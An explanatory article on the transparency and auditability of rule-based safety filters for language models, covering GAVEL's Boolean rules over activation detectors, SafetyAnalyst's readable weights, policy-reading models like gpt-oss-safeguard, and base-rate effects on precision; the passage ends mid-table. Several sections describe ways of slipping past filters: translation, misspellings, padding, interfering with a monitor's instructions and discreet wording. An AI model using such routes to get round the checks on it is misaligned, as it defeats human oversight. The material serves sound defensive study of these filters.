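# Transparency and auditability of rule-based safety filters for AI systems

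## What rule-based safety filters are and what auditing one involves

A safety filter is a component, separate from an AI model's own training, that checks the model's inputs, its outputs, or what happens in between. It blocks, changes or flags material that fails a check. Developers also call these filters guardrails. They add a second layer of protection to a model already trained to refuse some requests. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of such filters, counts a jailbreak (an attempt to extract forbidden content) as successful only if it gets past both layers.

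Some filters apply explicit rules, each stating a condition and its consequence in a form that a person can read and change. Others apply judgements that a model learned from examples, and many combine the two. Researchers disagree about how much of a filter should consist of readable rules. Supporters argue that outsiders can check and correct such rules. Critics reply that written rules miss cases their writers did not foresee, and that publishing them helps attackers as well as auditors.

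### Where a filter sits and what it does

A filter on the prompt runs before the model does, so a blocked request never uses the model's computing time. But the harm may not be visible at that point. Wang and colleagues, for example, describe attacks that split a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces. A filter on the output checks the actual answer, but the user may have to wait longer for it.

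Filters can also work on the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. A request in disguised wording may still produce recognizable activations. Building such a filter requires access to the model's internals, which customers of a commercial model usually lack.

Tool calls matter when the model is an agent, a system that sends mail, makes payments or edits files through other software. An attacker can plant instructions in a web page the agent opens, and the agent's actions then cause the damage. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types*, part of the documentation for its filter toolkit, therefore includes checks on tool calls, their arguments and their results. It also covers checks on retrieved documents and on the course of a conversation, though checks on input and output are the most common.

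When a filter fires, the user usually gets a stock refusal instead of an answer. Milder responses mentioned in NVIDIA's *Guardrails Process* include masking sensitive data in a message or rephrasing the message before the model receives it. Some filters only raise an alert. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) studies detectors that score the record of an agent's tool calls after the session has ended and pass suspicious sessions to an analyst. Such a filter can identify a hijacked agent, but only after the agent has acted, for example by sending a payment.

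### Four ways rules enter a filter

Suppose a company wants to stop its chatbot from writing phishing messages, which trick people into giving up passwords or clicking harmful links. It could write that rule in any of these forms:

| How the rule enters | One-line example | What determines whether it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Word or pattern list | Block any answer that contains "verify your account" | A comparison of characters |
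| Logical condition over learned detectors | Refuse if "creating content" AND ("telling someone to click" OR "asking for personal information") | Detectors that learned each feature from examples |
| Written policy read by a model | "Do not write messages that impersonate an organisation to obtain passwords. Staff training material is allowed." | A language model's interpretation of the policy and the case |
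| Written specification used to generate training data | "Harmful: requests for a fake bank message. Harmless: questions about how to recognise one." | A classifier that learned from examples generated to fit the specification |

Only the word or pattern list is fully readable. Anyone who has the list and the message can work out by hand whether the filter will fire, and why. This kind of filter works well where the harm has a recognisable form, such as a phone number or a known malicious link. *Bridging the Safety Gap* (Han, Avestimehr and He, 2025) reports that simple rule-based checks handled malicious links in model outputs with 100% accuracy, but notes that they fail on harms that depend on meaning.

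A test by Broadhurst, Safi and colleagues (2026), in *Lattice*, shows the size of that gap. They ran a filter for keywords such as "suicide" and "kill" on 652 conversations, half of them harmful. Of the conversations it flagged, 95% were harmful, but it caught only 32% of the harmful ones. The filter was a baseline for their own system, so a more careful list might do better, though it would still have to anticipate the words people use.

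Logical conditions over detectors aim to avoid this problem by matching features of meaning. A detector is a learned component that reports whether one named feature, such as "making a threat", is present. *GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) contains phishing rules much like the one in the table. The AND and the OR in these rules are as easy to read as a keyword, but a detector's name doesn't show exactly what it detects. The builders attached the name "asking for personal information" to a pattern in the activations, and the pattern may match the name well or badly.

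When a filter's rules are a written policy, an auditor can read the policy but not the model that interprets it. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) describes models that the company trained to interpret such policies. The operator can change the policy without retraining the model, whereas earlier filters, according to *AdaGuard* (2026), scored text against a fixed set of categories. But the model may misapply even a clearly written rule. *SafePyramid* (2026) tested ten leading language models and five specialised filter models on policies supplied with the case, and found them far from reliable, especially where one rule depended on another or the policy defined a new concept.

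In some filters, a written specification affects decisions only indirectly, through the training data. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the best-known example. Developers use the specification to generate examples of harmful and harmless text, then train a classifier on them. When the filter runs, the classifier's learned parameters determine the result, so editing the specification has no effect until the developers generate new examples and retrain.

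Programmable toolkits can make a filter look more readable than it is. In NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's open-source toolkit, developers write the steps of a conversation in a small language called Colang. The paper *NeMo Guardrails* (Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues, 2023) includes a short script that runs `check_jailbreak` on any user message and, if the result is "not allowed", removes the last message and informs the user. `check_jailbreak` is itself a prompt to a language model, which judges whether the message is acceptable, so the script is not the complete rule.

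Their results also depend on that model, so the same script could perform quite differently with another one. With checks on both input and output, GPT-3.5-turbo blocked close to 99% of harmful requests, against 93% without them, and wrongly blocked 2% of helpful ones. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) notes that toolkits of this kind offer several control points that people can inspect, but that the guarantee is only as strong as each check.

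### What an auditor can inspect

Transparency is how much a filter's owner discloses about its rules, workings, performance and individual decisions, and to whom. Auditability is how well someone other than the builder can check whether the filter does what it should. For example, a filter would be fairly transparent but hardly auditable if a company published a forty-page policy for it and gave nobody the means to test whether the filter follows that policy.

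An auditor may examine the rule text, the components that apply it, individual decisions, or measured performance, depending on what they want to find out.

The *rule text* shows what the builders intended. An auditor can check it for contradictions, vague terms and harms the rules omit. For a pattern list, reading the text is also an inspection of the mechanism, but for the other kinds of filter it doesn't show whether the mechanism does what the text describes.

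The *components* include the detectors, the examples they learned from, the model that interprets a policy and the exact prompt it receives. They also include thresholds, the scores above which a detector counts as having fired. A builder who raises a threshold changes what the filter blocks without editing the rule, so an audit of the rule's text alone would miss the change.

*Individual decisions* matter most to a person whose request the filter refused, and they are much easier to audit when the filter keeps records. *Language Model Security Modules* (2026) describes a filter with rules over learned features that records which rule caused each refusal. An operator can run it once with enforcement disabled and work out what any subset of the rules would have let through. When the researchers replayed all six rules this way, the result agreed with the deployed filter to within one percentage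 point. A model's written explanation of its own decision is weaker evidence than such a record. *RealGuard* (2026), whose filter writes such explanations for human reviewers, cautions that they may be misleading.

Auditors determine *measured performance* by running the filter on labeled cases and counting its mistakes. An outsider can do this without seeing the rules if the owner allows the testing. Somebody has to decide which cases count as harmful, so two auditors with different standards will get different error rates from the same filter.

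Good results on one part of an audit can also hide failures elsewhere. Coverage is the share of important harms that the builders intended the filter to catch. Robustness is how well the filter keeps catching those harms when someone tries to evade it. An auditable filter can still have poor coverage or robustness, as an invented example shows.

A bank lists ten harms, including phishing, that its chatbot must not assist. Its filter starts as a public list of twenty phishing phrases, and every match is logged. Anyone can check the filter in an afternoon, so it is very easy to audit. But it covers only one of the ten harms, and it misses altered spellings such as "ver1fy your account".

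The bank then rebuilds the filter around a classifier trained on examples of all ten harms, so the filter now covers all of them. But the supplier discloses nothing, keeps no logs and forbids outside testing, and users soon discover that translating a request into Zulu gets it past the classifier.

After complaints, the supplier narrows the filter to phishing again and spends a year retraining it against hired attackers, until none of them gets through. The filter is now robust, but it ignores nine of the ten harms and outsiders still cannot check it.

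### Error rates and rare harms

Two rates describe the mistakes a filter makes on a given set of cases:

*True positive rate = harmful cases flagged ÷ all harmful cases*

*False positive rate = harmless cases flagged ÷ all harmless cases*

Neither the true positive rate nor the false positive rate is meaningful without the other. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) formalizes the limiting cases by defining a filter as "sound" if it blocks every forbidden output and "permissive" if it passes every permitted one. A useless filter can meet either definition, since a filter that blocks everything is sound, with a true positive rate of 100%, and one that passes everything is permissive, with a false positive rate of zero.

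Even the two rates together do not show how many of the flags are correct, because that depends on how common harm is. Suppose 1,000 of 1,000,000 exchanges are harmful, and a filter flags 95% of harmful exchanges and 1% of harmless ones. It will flag 950 harmful exchanges and 9,990 harmless ones. Fewer than 9% of those 10,940 flags are correct, so a reviewer checking them will see more than ten false alarms for every real case.

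The share of flags that are correct is the filter's precision. If π is the share of cases that are harmful (the base rate), TPR the true positive rate and FPR the false positive rate, then

*Precision = (π × TPR) ÷ (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)*

On a test set where half the cases are harmful, the same filter would have a precision of about 99%. This matters in practice because test sets often contain a large share of harmful cases. Abbasi and colleagues examined eleven evaluations of detectors for hijacked or misbehaving agents and found that attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test cases, and that none of the evaluations varied that share. In their own experiments, one detector ranked an attacked session above a harmless one about 88% of the time, but when 2% of sessions contained attacks, it raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one.

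The keyword filter that Broadhurst and colleagues tested had 95% precision on a set that was half harmful, which implies a false positive rate of roughly 1.7%. If the filter's error rates stayed the same across a million exchanges, with 1 in 1,000 harmful, it would raise about 320 correct flags and about 17,000 false ones.

Real base rates can be lower still. Raicu, in *About Chatbot Psychosis*, quotes an OpenAI estimate that 0.01% of ChatGPT messages show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. A filter that caught 95% of those messages and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would produce 95 correct flags and 9,999 false ones per million messages.

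A filter's false positive rate also varies, rising when harmless cases resemble harmful ones, as when a nurse asks about overdoses. Abbasi and colleagues found that their detector's precision varied between about 4% and 12% when they changed only the share of these look-alikes. An auditor therefore needs to know both how much harmless traffic the builders tested on and what kind it was.

The acceptable number of false alarms depends on what the filter does when it is triggered. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) notes that more false alarms may be justified when the filter prompts a callback before a large bank transfer than when it blocks routine calls. The paper also recommends reporting precision over a plausible range of base rates, since nobody knows the true rate exactly.

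## The case for explicit logical rules

The case for explicit rules is clearest when a filter makes a mistake. Suppose a company trains a classifier on thousands of hateful posts, and the classifier then blocks a student who asks about wedding customs in Ethiopia. The company can see that the score was too high, but not which part of the conversation raised it. Its main remedy is to gather more examples and retrain the classifier, and it must then test everything again to find out what else changed. Rozenfeld and colleagues, who built GAVEL, argue that such errors occur because misuse datasets are broad. A detector trained on hate speech learns to respond to the topic of ethnicity as well as the abuse, so it also flags harmless talk about ethnic cultures.

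Writing an explicit rule requires deciding in advance what counts as a violation. The rule can forbid a combination of actions while allowing each one alone. For example, a shop's chatbot may discuss gift cards or ask for a customer's address, but a chatbot that does both and then tells the customer to send a gift card is probably running a scam. Once the company has written the rule down, its lawyers, customers or regulator can dispute the definition before anyone gets hurt.

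When a rule fires, GAVEL shows the operator which rule matched and which words in the conversation triggered each part of it. If the "hate speech" part matched an innocent sentence about a wedding, the detector for that part needs fixing. If every part matched correctly and the conversation was still harmless, the rule is too broad. These faults need different repairs, and the operator couldn't distinguish them from a single score.

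Organizations can share explicit rules, as computer security teams already do with detection rules for tools such as Snort, which inspects network traffic, and YARA, which inspects files. Cisco's threat-research group, Talos, published Snort rules alongside Microsoft's monthly security update in August 2026. The software company Elastic released YARA rules with its analysis of a backdoor in the XZ compression utility. A hospital with two IT staff can load such rules without repeating the research behind them, though a rule helps only while attackers keep to the pattern it describes.

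AI developers have no equivalent, according to slides that Rozenfeld and colleagues presented at the ICLR 2026 machine-learning conference. Teams solve the same problems separately and don't share what they learn about how people misuse models. GAVEL is the group's attempt to build something teams could share.

### How GAVEL works

GAVEL, released in January 2026, applies its rules to a model's activations rather than its text, so rewording a threat should not be enough to hide it.

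The rules refer to 23 "cognitive elements", which are named things the model might be doing or discussing. Seven are directives to the user, such as to click, buy or send something. Three are tasks, such as creating content or building trust. Six are behaviours, such as threatening someone or posing as a human. The other seven are topics, such as taxation and payment tools. Each element has a short definition. "Threaten", for instance, covers intimidation through threats of harm, legal or tax consequences, or urgent escalation.

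Choosing elements of the right size takes some judgement. If they are very narrow, a rule about hate speech has to list every variety of it, and if they are very broad, the false alarms return. Rozenfeld and colleagues recommend starting from one concrete misuse, such as automating a financial phone scam, picking a few elements that describe it, and then writing the rule.

A detector learns what an element looks like inside a model from a set of example texts. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 generated these texts. The set for "Threaten" contains sentences like "You will regret this unless you pay me." Because the sets are ordinary text, anyone can read them, and the owner of any open model can use them.

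Feeding the model these sentences alone gave weak results. A model that reads a threat does not necessarily represent the act of making one. The researchers wrapped each sentence in an instruction of the form "Think about [element] while revising the following" and recorded the activations as the model wrote its revision. The elements were easier to recognise in these activations than in those from when the model only read the sentence, or revised it under an instruction that didn't name the element.

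For each token (a word or piece of a word) the model writes, GAVEL collects the outputs of the attention mechanism, which brings in information from earlier tokens. It takes these outputs from the middle and later layers and joins them into one list of numbers. Detectors built on them caught 95.5% of violations on average, compared with 82.3% for detectors built on another part of the network.

A small neural network then learns to recognise the elements from about 300 samples of each, with a fifth held back. It reads five tokens at a time and produces 23 probabilities, one per element. These needn't add up to one, because a model can build trust and discuss tax in the same sentence. Although every training sample carried a single label, the detector could still find several elements at once. In 54% of the test dialogues, more than one element passed its threshold on the same token.

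GAVEL next reduces the conversation to a presence vector, a list of 23 ones and zeros. An entry becomes 1 if its element has passed the threshold on any token within a chosen window. In the experiments the window usually covered the whole conversation. The rules are Boolean formulas over this vector, built from AND, OR and NOT, though none of the nine published rules uses NOT:

| Misuse | Rule |
|---|---|
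| Phishing | Create Content AND (Click/Enter OR Provide/Give OR Personal Information) |
| SQL injection (malicious database commands) | SQL Query Crafting AND Incorrect SQL Syntax |
| Reinforcing delusions | Conspiratorial AND (Engage Emotionally OR Masquerade as Human OR Sycophantic) |
| Anti-LGBTQ content | Create Content AND LGBTQ+ AND (Threaten OR Spreading Hate Speech) |
| Election propaganda | Create Content AND Electoral Politics |
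| Racist content | Create Content AND Ethnoracial Identity AND (Threaten OR Spreading Hate Speech) |
| Tax-authority scam | Threaten AND Taxation |
| Romance scam | Engage Emotionally AND (any directive OR Payment Tools) AND (Build Trust OR Masquerade as Human) |
| Online-shopping scam | Personal Information AND Payment Tools AND any directive |

When a formula is true, GAVEL can stop the model, replace its answer with a prepared one, or alter the model's activations to steer it away from the behaviour. The researchers tested only whether the rules detect violations, and left these interventions to existing methods.

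An operator who finds yes-or-no results too blunt can use a score instead. For a rule that requires k elements together, the score is the geometric mean of their probabilities:

*Score = (P₁ × P₂ × … × Pₖ)^(1/k)*

If a rule requires two elements and each has a probability of 0.9, the score is 0.9. If one probability falls to 0.05 while the other stays at 0.9, the score drops to about 0.21. The operator can raise or lower the cut-off for each rule.

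### One conversation through the phishing rule

The readable form of the phishing rule is `refuse if task:creating_content AND (directive:click OR directive:grant OR directive:personal_information)`.

Suppose a user asks how banks usually word their emails, and the model describes the style without any element passing its threshold. Every entry in the presence vector is 0, so the rule is false. The user then asks for an email from a bank about a locked account. As the model starts drafting, "Create Content" passes its threshold and its entry becomes 1. The rule is still false because it also requires at least one of the three elements in brackets. A few lines later, the model writes that the customer should follow a link, and the entry for "Click/Enter" becomes 1. The formula is now 1 AND (1 OR 0 OR 0), which is true. GAVEL stops the model in the middle of the email, and the operator can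 see the rule and the words that triggered it.

Suppose a theatre asks for a newsletter with a button for booking seats. The model creates content and tells readers to click, so the formula is true again. The rule has no condition for deception or impersonating an organisation, so the filter will block the newsletter if the detectors work as named. Anyone who reads the rule carefully can find this problem before deployment, which is an advantage over a classifier.

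The problem is harder to fix than to find. According to the GAVEL paper, operators can update safeguards without retraining the detector, but this holds only when the new rule uses existing elements. None of the 23 elements represents impersonating an organisation, so the theatre's supplier would need to write example texts for a new element and retrain the detector.

The published rule also contains a mistake. Its readable version uses "grant", meaning the model's output includes an instruction to give permission or access, but the formula behind it uses "Provide/Give", which concerns handing over information. Someone reading the first version would expect the rule to catch a message asking for remote access to a computer, but the formula has no term for that. An auditor therefore needs the formula that actually runs.

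### Results on nine kinds of misuse

Rozenfeld and colleagues tested GAVEL on the nine kinds of misuse in the table, mostly with Mistral-7B, a small open model. For each kind, GPT-4.1 wrote 150 conversations containing the violation and 500 harmless ones on closely related subjects. The harmless set for racism, for example, has questions about the culture and history of particular ethnic groups. GPT-5 checked the conversations, which had 7 to 18 exchanges because a romance scam may look innocent for a long time. The researchers set aside 50 of the 150 violating conversations for choosing thresholds.

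The main measure was AUC, the probability that a filter scores a randomly chosen violation higher than a randomly chosen harmless case. GAVEL's average AUC was 0.99, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Its average balanced accuracy, the mean of the share of violations it caught and the share of harmless cases it let through, was 0.96. It caught 94% of the violations.

The researchers compared it with several existing safeguards, including Meta's filter model Llama Guard 4, OpenAI's moderation service, and RepBending, which retrains the protected model itself. They also trained a classifier on the same kind of activations to recognise each misuse directly, without elements or rules. The last two columns of the table show false positives on UltraChat and DialogueSum, two collections of ordinary conversation.

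| Method | Average AUC | Balanced accuracy | False positives, related harmless dialogues | False positives, UltraChat | False positives, DialogueSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAVEL | 0.99 | 0.96 | under 1% | 8.8% | 0.8% |
| Classifier on activations | 0.97 | 0.92 | 7% | 3% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 3% | 1% | 1% |
| RepBending | 0.87 | 0.87 | 2% | 0% | 12% |
| OpenAI moderation | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0% | 0% | 3% |

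The most informative comparison is between GAVEL and the classifier on activations, because they differ mainly in GAVEL's use of rules. On phishing, the classifier wrongly flagged 35% of the related harmless dialogues, while GAVEL flagged almost none. This supports the claim that detectors trained on broad datasets learn the wrong things. But on tax-authority scams, the classifier did better, with a balanced accuracy of 0.99 compared with 0.92 for GAVEL.

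The gap between GAVEL and the commercial filters is weaker evidence, because GAVEL had a rule for every category in the test. OpenAI's moderation service caught none of the election propaganda or the tax and shopping scams, presumably because OpenAI did not build it to detect them.

Some of the near-zero false positive rates are also less certain than they look. GAVEL's rates for online-shopping scams and racism are both 0% in the main results, but 4% and 2% in a comparison with GPT-4, and 14% and 9% in an experiment on which activations to use. Different thresholds or training runs may explain the variation, but an operator who relied only on the main results would expect fewer false alarms than the same design produced elsewhere in the paper.

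### False alarms on ordinary conversations

The 8.8% rate on UltraChat, a collection of instructional conversations, is the result that fits least well with the claim that rules bring precision. It is higher than any other method's rate in the full comparison, including that of the classifier without rules. On DialogueSum, a collection of everyday dialogues, the rate was 0.8%.

Three features of the design probably explain why both figures exceed the near-zero rate on the constructed dialogues. GPT-4.1 wrote the example texts for the elements, the violations and the related harmless dialogues, so the prose in the main test resembled the detector's training text. The researchers also used held-out conversations from the same misuse sets to choose the thresholds. Finally, GAVEL needs no harmless text for training, which the researchers count as an advantage. This saves effort, but it also means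 that the detector was never trained on ordinary conversation.

UltraChat is harder for these rules than DialogueSum because it contains instructional conversations, in which people ask an assistant to write things. Four of the nine rules require "Create Content", and two of those require very little else. An essay about a presidential election satisfies the propaganda rule as written, whether or not it takes a side. The everyday conversations in DialogueSum rarely produce articles or reports, so those four rules have little chance to fire.

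A test with GPT-4 also suggests that the propaganda rule is too broad. GPT-4 flagged 30% of the harmless election dialogues when it was given the definitions behind GAVEL's rules. Without the definitions it flagged none, but it also caught fewer of the real violations (66% instead of 85%). GAVEL flagged only 1% or 2% of these harmless dialogues, so its detectors probably respond to something narrower than the names "Create Content" and "Electoral Politics" suggest.

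Small error rates also add up across rules, because in deployment a harmless conversation has to get past all nine. If each rule wrongly fired on 1% of harmless conversations, independently of the others, the nine would flag about 8.6% of them. With a shared library of hundreds of rules, each rule would need a far lower error rate, or operators would have to switch on only a few.

The difference between the two collections matters a great deal at realistic rates of harmful use. If 1 in 1,000 of a million conversations were harmful, GAVEL, with its average detection rate of 94%, would flag 940 of them correctly. It would also raise about 8,000 false flags if the harmless traffic resembled DialogueSum, or about 88,000 if it resembled UltraChat. A company with a general writing assistant could hardly let such a filter refuse requests by itself, but the owner of a narrow customer-service bot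 might find it acceptable.

### Whether the rules travel

The argument for sharing rules holds only if they work outside the laboratory that wrote them. GAVEL's results are encouraging. Rozenfeld and colleagues used the same example texts and rules to protect three other small models, Llama3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4B. The weaker models had noisier activations, but the researchers report that combining several elements in one rule partly made up for the noise.

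They also translated four of the tests into Spanish and Mandarin while keeping the example texts in English. Phishing detection stayed at 95% in Spanish and fell to 86% in Mandarin. Tax scam detection rose from 86% to 97% in Spanish and 98% in Mandarin. A community could therefore maintain its example texts in one language. Running the detector added less than 1% to the time Mistral-7B needed for each token, so speed would not be an obstacle.

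Still, a GAVEL rule is less portable than a YARA rule. A YARA rule that looks for a string of bytes gives the same result on every computer. Someone who downloads a GAVEL rule needs access to their own model's activations, and must run the example texts through that model, train a detector and set thresholds. The resulting filter may behave differently from the sender's.

A shared library hardly exists yet. The researchers have released their code, their datasets and a tool for writing rules, but the starting vocabulary has only 23 elements and nine rules. SC Media's *New AI security approach analyzes model internals*, a report on the method's presentation at the Black Hat USA 2026 security conference, says the method is still a research project.

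### Tests against evasion

Rozenfeld and colleagues also compared GAVEL with GPT-4, which judged the text of the conversation. GPT-4 did about as well as GAVEL on undisguised violations when given the same definitions. The researchers then tried three fixed strategies for hiding a violation: surrounding it with unrelated material, interfering with the monitoring model's instructions, and wording it more discreetly. The percentages below are averages of the detection rates the paper reports for the nine kinds of misuse, with the worst result in brackets.

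| Strategy | GAVEL | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated material | 94% (tax scams, 86%) | 23% (tax scams, 0%) |
| Interference with the monitor | 94% (tax scams, 86%) | 56% (online-shopping scams, 12%) |
| Discreet wording | 95% (tax scams, 71%) | 84% (delusions, 56%) |

Much of GAVEL's large lead comes from the design of the test. GAVEL's detector is a small network that reads activations and takes no instructions, so attacks that interfere with a monitor's instructions don't work on it. Unrelated material can't dilute the presence vector either, because an element that appears once stays present for the rest of the window. These strengths help against attackers who use those methods, but they are little evidence of how GAVEL would perform against an attacker who knows how it works and targets its detector.

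Discreet wording is closer to such an attack, and GAVEL did worse than GPT-4 on discreetly worded tax scams (71% against 91%). The tax rule requires "Threaten", so it would miss a scammer who persuades instead of threatening. This may explain the missed cases.

The researchers acknowledge that someone could try to cause the harm without activating the elements. They expect this to be difficult, because a scam that depends on a threat becomes less effective without one. But they did not test such attacks, leaving that to future work.

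### A second design: readable weights

A filter can also state explicitly how it weighs considerations, instead of listing forbidden combinations. In *SAFETYANALYST*, Li, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built a filter for user prompts that estimates the consequences of a model complying with the request, then adds them up with a formula that people can read.

A language model first lists everyone a helpful answer might affect. For each, it lists actions that could do harm or good, and the effects of each action. Every effect gets a likelihood (low, medium or high), an extent (from minor to major) and a label for whether it would be immediate or delayed. The researchers call the result a harm-benefit tree. In their example, a user asks for an explanation of why businesses should not hire homeless people. The harms in the tree include discrimination against homeless people, and the benefits include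 government agencies possibly using the answer as evidence for better oversight of AI. A reader may well find that benefit far-fetched, and can object to it because the tree lists it.

A separate formula turns the tree into a score:

*Harmfulness = Σ (γ × W_action × W_likelihood × W_extent × W_immediacy)*

The sum runs over every effect on every affected party. Each W is a weight for the category that the model assigned, and γ contains the discounts for delayed effects and for benefits. Benefits count as negative, so they lower the total. The formula has 28 adjustable weights: 16 for types of harmful action, five for the likelihood and extent of harms, five for the likelihood and extent of benefits, and the two discounts. Li and colleagues chose the values that best predicted the labels of 250 harmful and 250 harmless prompts.

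The fitted weights are open to criticism, unlike a classifier's millions of parameters. Defamation received the highest weight of any harmful action, above child harm and self-harm. Unlikely effects counted for almost nothing, even if they were severe. A benefit counted for only 7.59% as much as a harm, so about thirteen comparable benefits would be needed to cancel a single harm. An operator that disagrees with these priorities can change the weights or refit them to labels from its own community. For a children's service, it could raise the weights for violence and sexual content without retraining the language model.

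The design also explains a verdict more reliably than a model's own written account does, because the score depends only on the tree and the weights, and anyone with both can recalculate it. The tree still comes from a language model, which may leave out a harm or invent a benefit. The 126 people who reviewed samples usually found the contents plausible, but they disagreed with one another a good deal.

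On six sets of test prompts, SafetyAnalyst reached an average F1 score of 0.812, while the best earlier filter, WildGuard, reached just under 0.72. F1 combines precision and the true positive rate into one number, and a perfect score is 1. GPT-4 scored slightly higher than SafetyAnalyst, at 0.816, without any special training.

SafetyAnalyst's lead over WildGuard depends on the averaging method. Li and colleagues weighted each prompt set by its size, and SORRY-Bench supplies more than half of all the prompts. SafetyAnalyst scored 0.75 on that set and WildGuard 0.58. WildGuard scored higher on four of the other five sets, and it leads slightly, 0.870 to 0.866, if all six count equally. The evidence therefore supports the more modest claim that a filter with a readable decision formula can roughly match opaque ones.

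SafetyAnalyst took 6.12 seconds per prompt, while WildGuard took 0.22 on the same hardware. Generating the harms and benefits in parallel halves SafetyAnalyst's time, but three seconds is still a long delay for a chatbot. The researchers recommend the system for uses where an explanation matters more than saving computation. They also caution that adding up harms and benefits is not enough for safe decisions, since some values may not be comparable on a single scale.

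### Are Boolean rules too rigid?

Rozenfeld and colleagues argue that GAVEL's demand for exact definitions is a strength. Where safety is critical, people need to know precisely what counts as a violation, which earlier activation-based methods could not show. This is their reply to the common-sense objection that neural networks represent abstract, graded concepts that a few ANDs and ORs can't capture. Organisations that disagree about definitions can choose and refine their own rules. GAVEL can also run beside other safeguards, so it needn't catch everything.

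On logic alone, the reply could be put more strongly. With 23 elements there are about 8.4 million possible presence vectors, and a Boolean formula can pick out any set of them exactly, so the logic itself doesn't limit which sets a rule can describe. Any rigidity in GAVEL must come from the choice of elements and the information the vector leaves out.

The vector doesn't record the order of events, so events far apart in a conversation can together satisfy a rule. Suppose a user gets help with a cover letter and, twenty messages later, asks how to restart a router. When the model tells the user to click a button, the phishing rule is satisfied. A shorter window would prevent this but might miss a romance scam that unfolds slowly. The researchers mention adaptive windows as a possibility and list better windowing as future work.

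GAVEL's definition of a violation is also only as exact as the detectors it relies on. The formula for racist content is exact, but it depends on an element called "Spreading Hate Speech", and deciding what belongs under that name takes the same difficult judgement that the old hate-speech classifier required. GAVEL moves this judgement into a smaller component, which helps an auditor test it separately and see when it caused an error.

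An additional test shows that Boolean rules can also describe fairly subtle, abstract behaviour. The researchers had a model covertly promote a medical service while appearing to give neutral advice. They wrote a rule that requires a healthcare topic, either deception or promotion, and either trust-building or role-playing. It caught 73% of 250 such conversations and wrongly flagged 1% of 100 harmless ones. GPT-4 caught 24% and flagged no harmless ones. However, somebody has to think of the behaviour and build the elements for such a rule, and most of the elements in this one were not among the original 23.

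To keep that work manageable, the researchers offer a tool in which language models write the elements, example texts and rules from a description of the misuse, and another model checks them. Without manual correction, the resulting filters caught 76% of phishing requests in one outside dataset, 97% of politically risky cases in another, and 91% and 98% of two kinds of hate speech in a third. The paper reports no false positive rates for these tests, so the precision of the automatic rules is unclear. Automatic rules also weaken the argument from exact definitions, which assumes that somebody accountable has decided what counts as a violation. That is true only if a person reads each rule before switching it on.

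## The case for written policies that a model applies

People can check a rule more easily when it is written in ordinary language, as most moderation rules already are. A forum's rule on harassment may run to several pages because the staff added a sentence after each disputed case. A company traditionally turns such a document into a classifier by rewriting it as instructions for human labellers and training a model on their decisions, as *Case as Judge* (2026) describes. If the company wants Boolean rules instead, it has to build a detector for every distinction in the document. A filter can avoid both jobs if a language model reads the document and applies it to each case.

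Written policies also handle context more easily. The supplier would have to retrain the detector to get the theatre's newsletter past GAVEL's phishing rule. With a written policy, it could add one sentence: "Allow messages that advertise the sender's own events." Other sentences could exempt a journalist who quotes a threat or a novelist whose villain makes one. Language models can already recognise quotation and fiction to some extent, so nobody has to build detectors for either.

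A written policy is also quicker to change. When a company redefines hate speech, it has to relabel its classifier's training data. Willner (2026) recalls in *AI is Removing Bottlenecks to Effective Content Moderation at Scale* that this took weeks or even months. Willner has worked in moderation for nearly two decades and co-founded Zentropi, which develops policy-based filters.

Written policies are easier to share than GAVEL's rules, because the recipient doesn't have to train a detector. ROOST, an organisation that promotes open-source safety tools, hosts a library of "policy packs" that includes OpenAI's policies on teenage safety and one on terrorist content from the Christchurch Call Foundation. The packs differ in structure, so ROOST advises users to check that a pack suits their model.

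### How gpt-oss-safeguard applies a policy

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025. It comes in two sizes, with about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters, and anyone can download and run it. OpenAI further trained its general-purpose gpt-oss models to label content under whatever policy the operator supplies.

The operator puts the policy in the system message, the part of a prompt reserved for instructions, and the content to check in the user message. The model works through the policy in writing, then gives its label in a separate channel. The label can be a single digit or can include the number of the violated rule and a short rationale. An auditor can read the policy, content, reasoning and label side by side, although the written reasoning may not be what produced the label.

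OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, prepared with ROOST, recommends a policy in four parts: instructions, definitions, criteria for what does and doesn't violate the policy, and a few examples near the boundary. It advises writers to avoid words like "generally" and to state which rule applies if two conflict. The model can process a policy of about 10,000 tokens, but early testing suggested that 400 to 600 tokens, about a page, works best. An organisation with a long handbook therefore has to shorten it or split it up first, which weakens the argument that the rules are already written.

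### A decision under a policy on fake reviews

An online shop could use a policy like this invented one:

```
FAKE REVIEWS

Instructions: Label the review 1 if it violates this policy
and 0 if it does not. Give the number of the violated rule.

Definition: A fake review is a product review whose own text
shows that FR1 or FR2 applies.

FR1: Nobody the writer knows has used the product.
FR2: The seller rewarded the writer for the review.
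Exception to FR2: A free sample of the product is not a reward.

Borderline example: "Bought this for my mother, who uses it
every day and loves it." Label: 0. The writer is reporting
the experience of someone who has used the product.
```

Suppose a customer writes: "The seller sent me this kettle free to try. It hasn't arrived yet, but their toaster was great, so five stars." The model should first check FR2 because the kettle was free. The exception for free samples means the review doesn't violate FR2, but that exception doesn't apply to FR1. The review violates FR1 because the kettle hasn't arrived, so nobody can have used it, and the toaster is a different product. The borderline example doesn't apply because the mother in it had used her present. The correct output is `{"violation": 1, "rule": "FR1"}`.

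If the shop later decides to ban reviews of free samples, it deletes the exception, and the new policy applies to the next review. The policy will still catch only fake reviews whose text shows they are fake, so it will miss one from a paid reviewer who convincingly describes using the kettle.

### OpenAI's accuracy results

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) contains one internal test and two on public datasets. In the internal test, OpenAI gave each model several policies at once and counted a case as correct only if the model's label was right under every policy. The public datasets are a moderation set that OpenAI published in 2022 and ToxicChat, which consists of users' questions to an open-source chatbot.

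| Model | Multi-policy accuracy | F1, 2022 moderation set | F1, ToxicChat |
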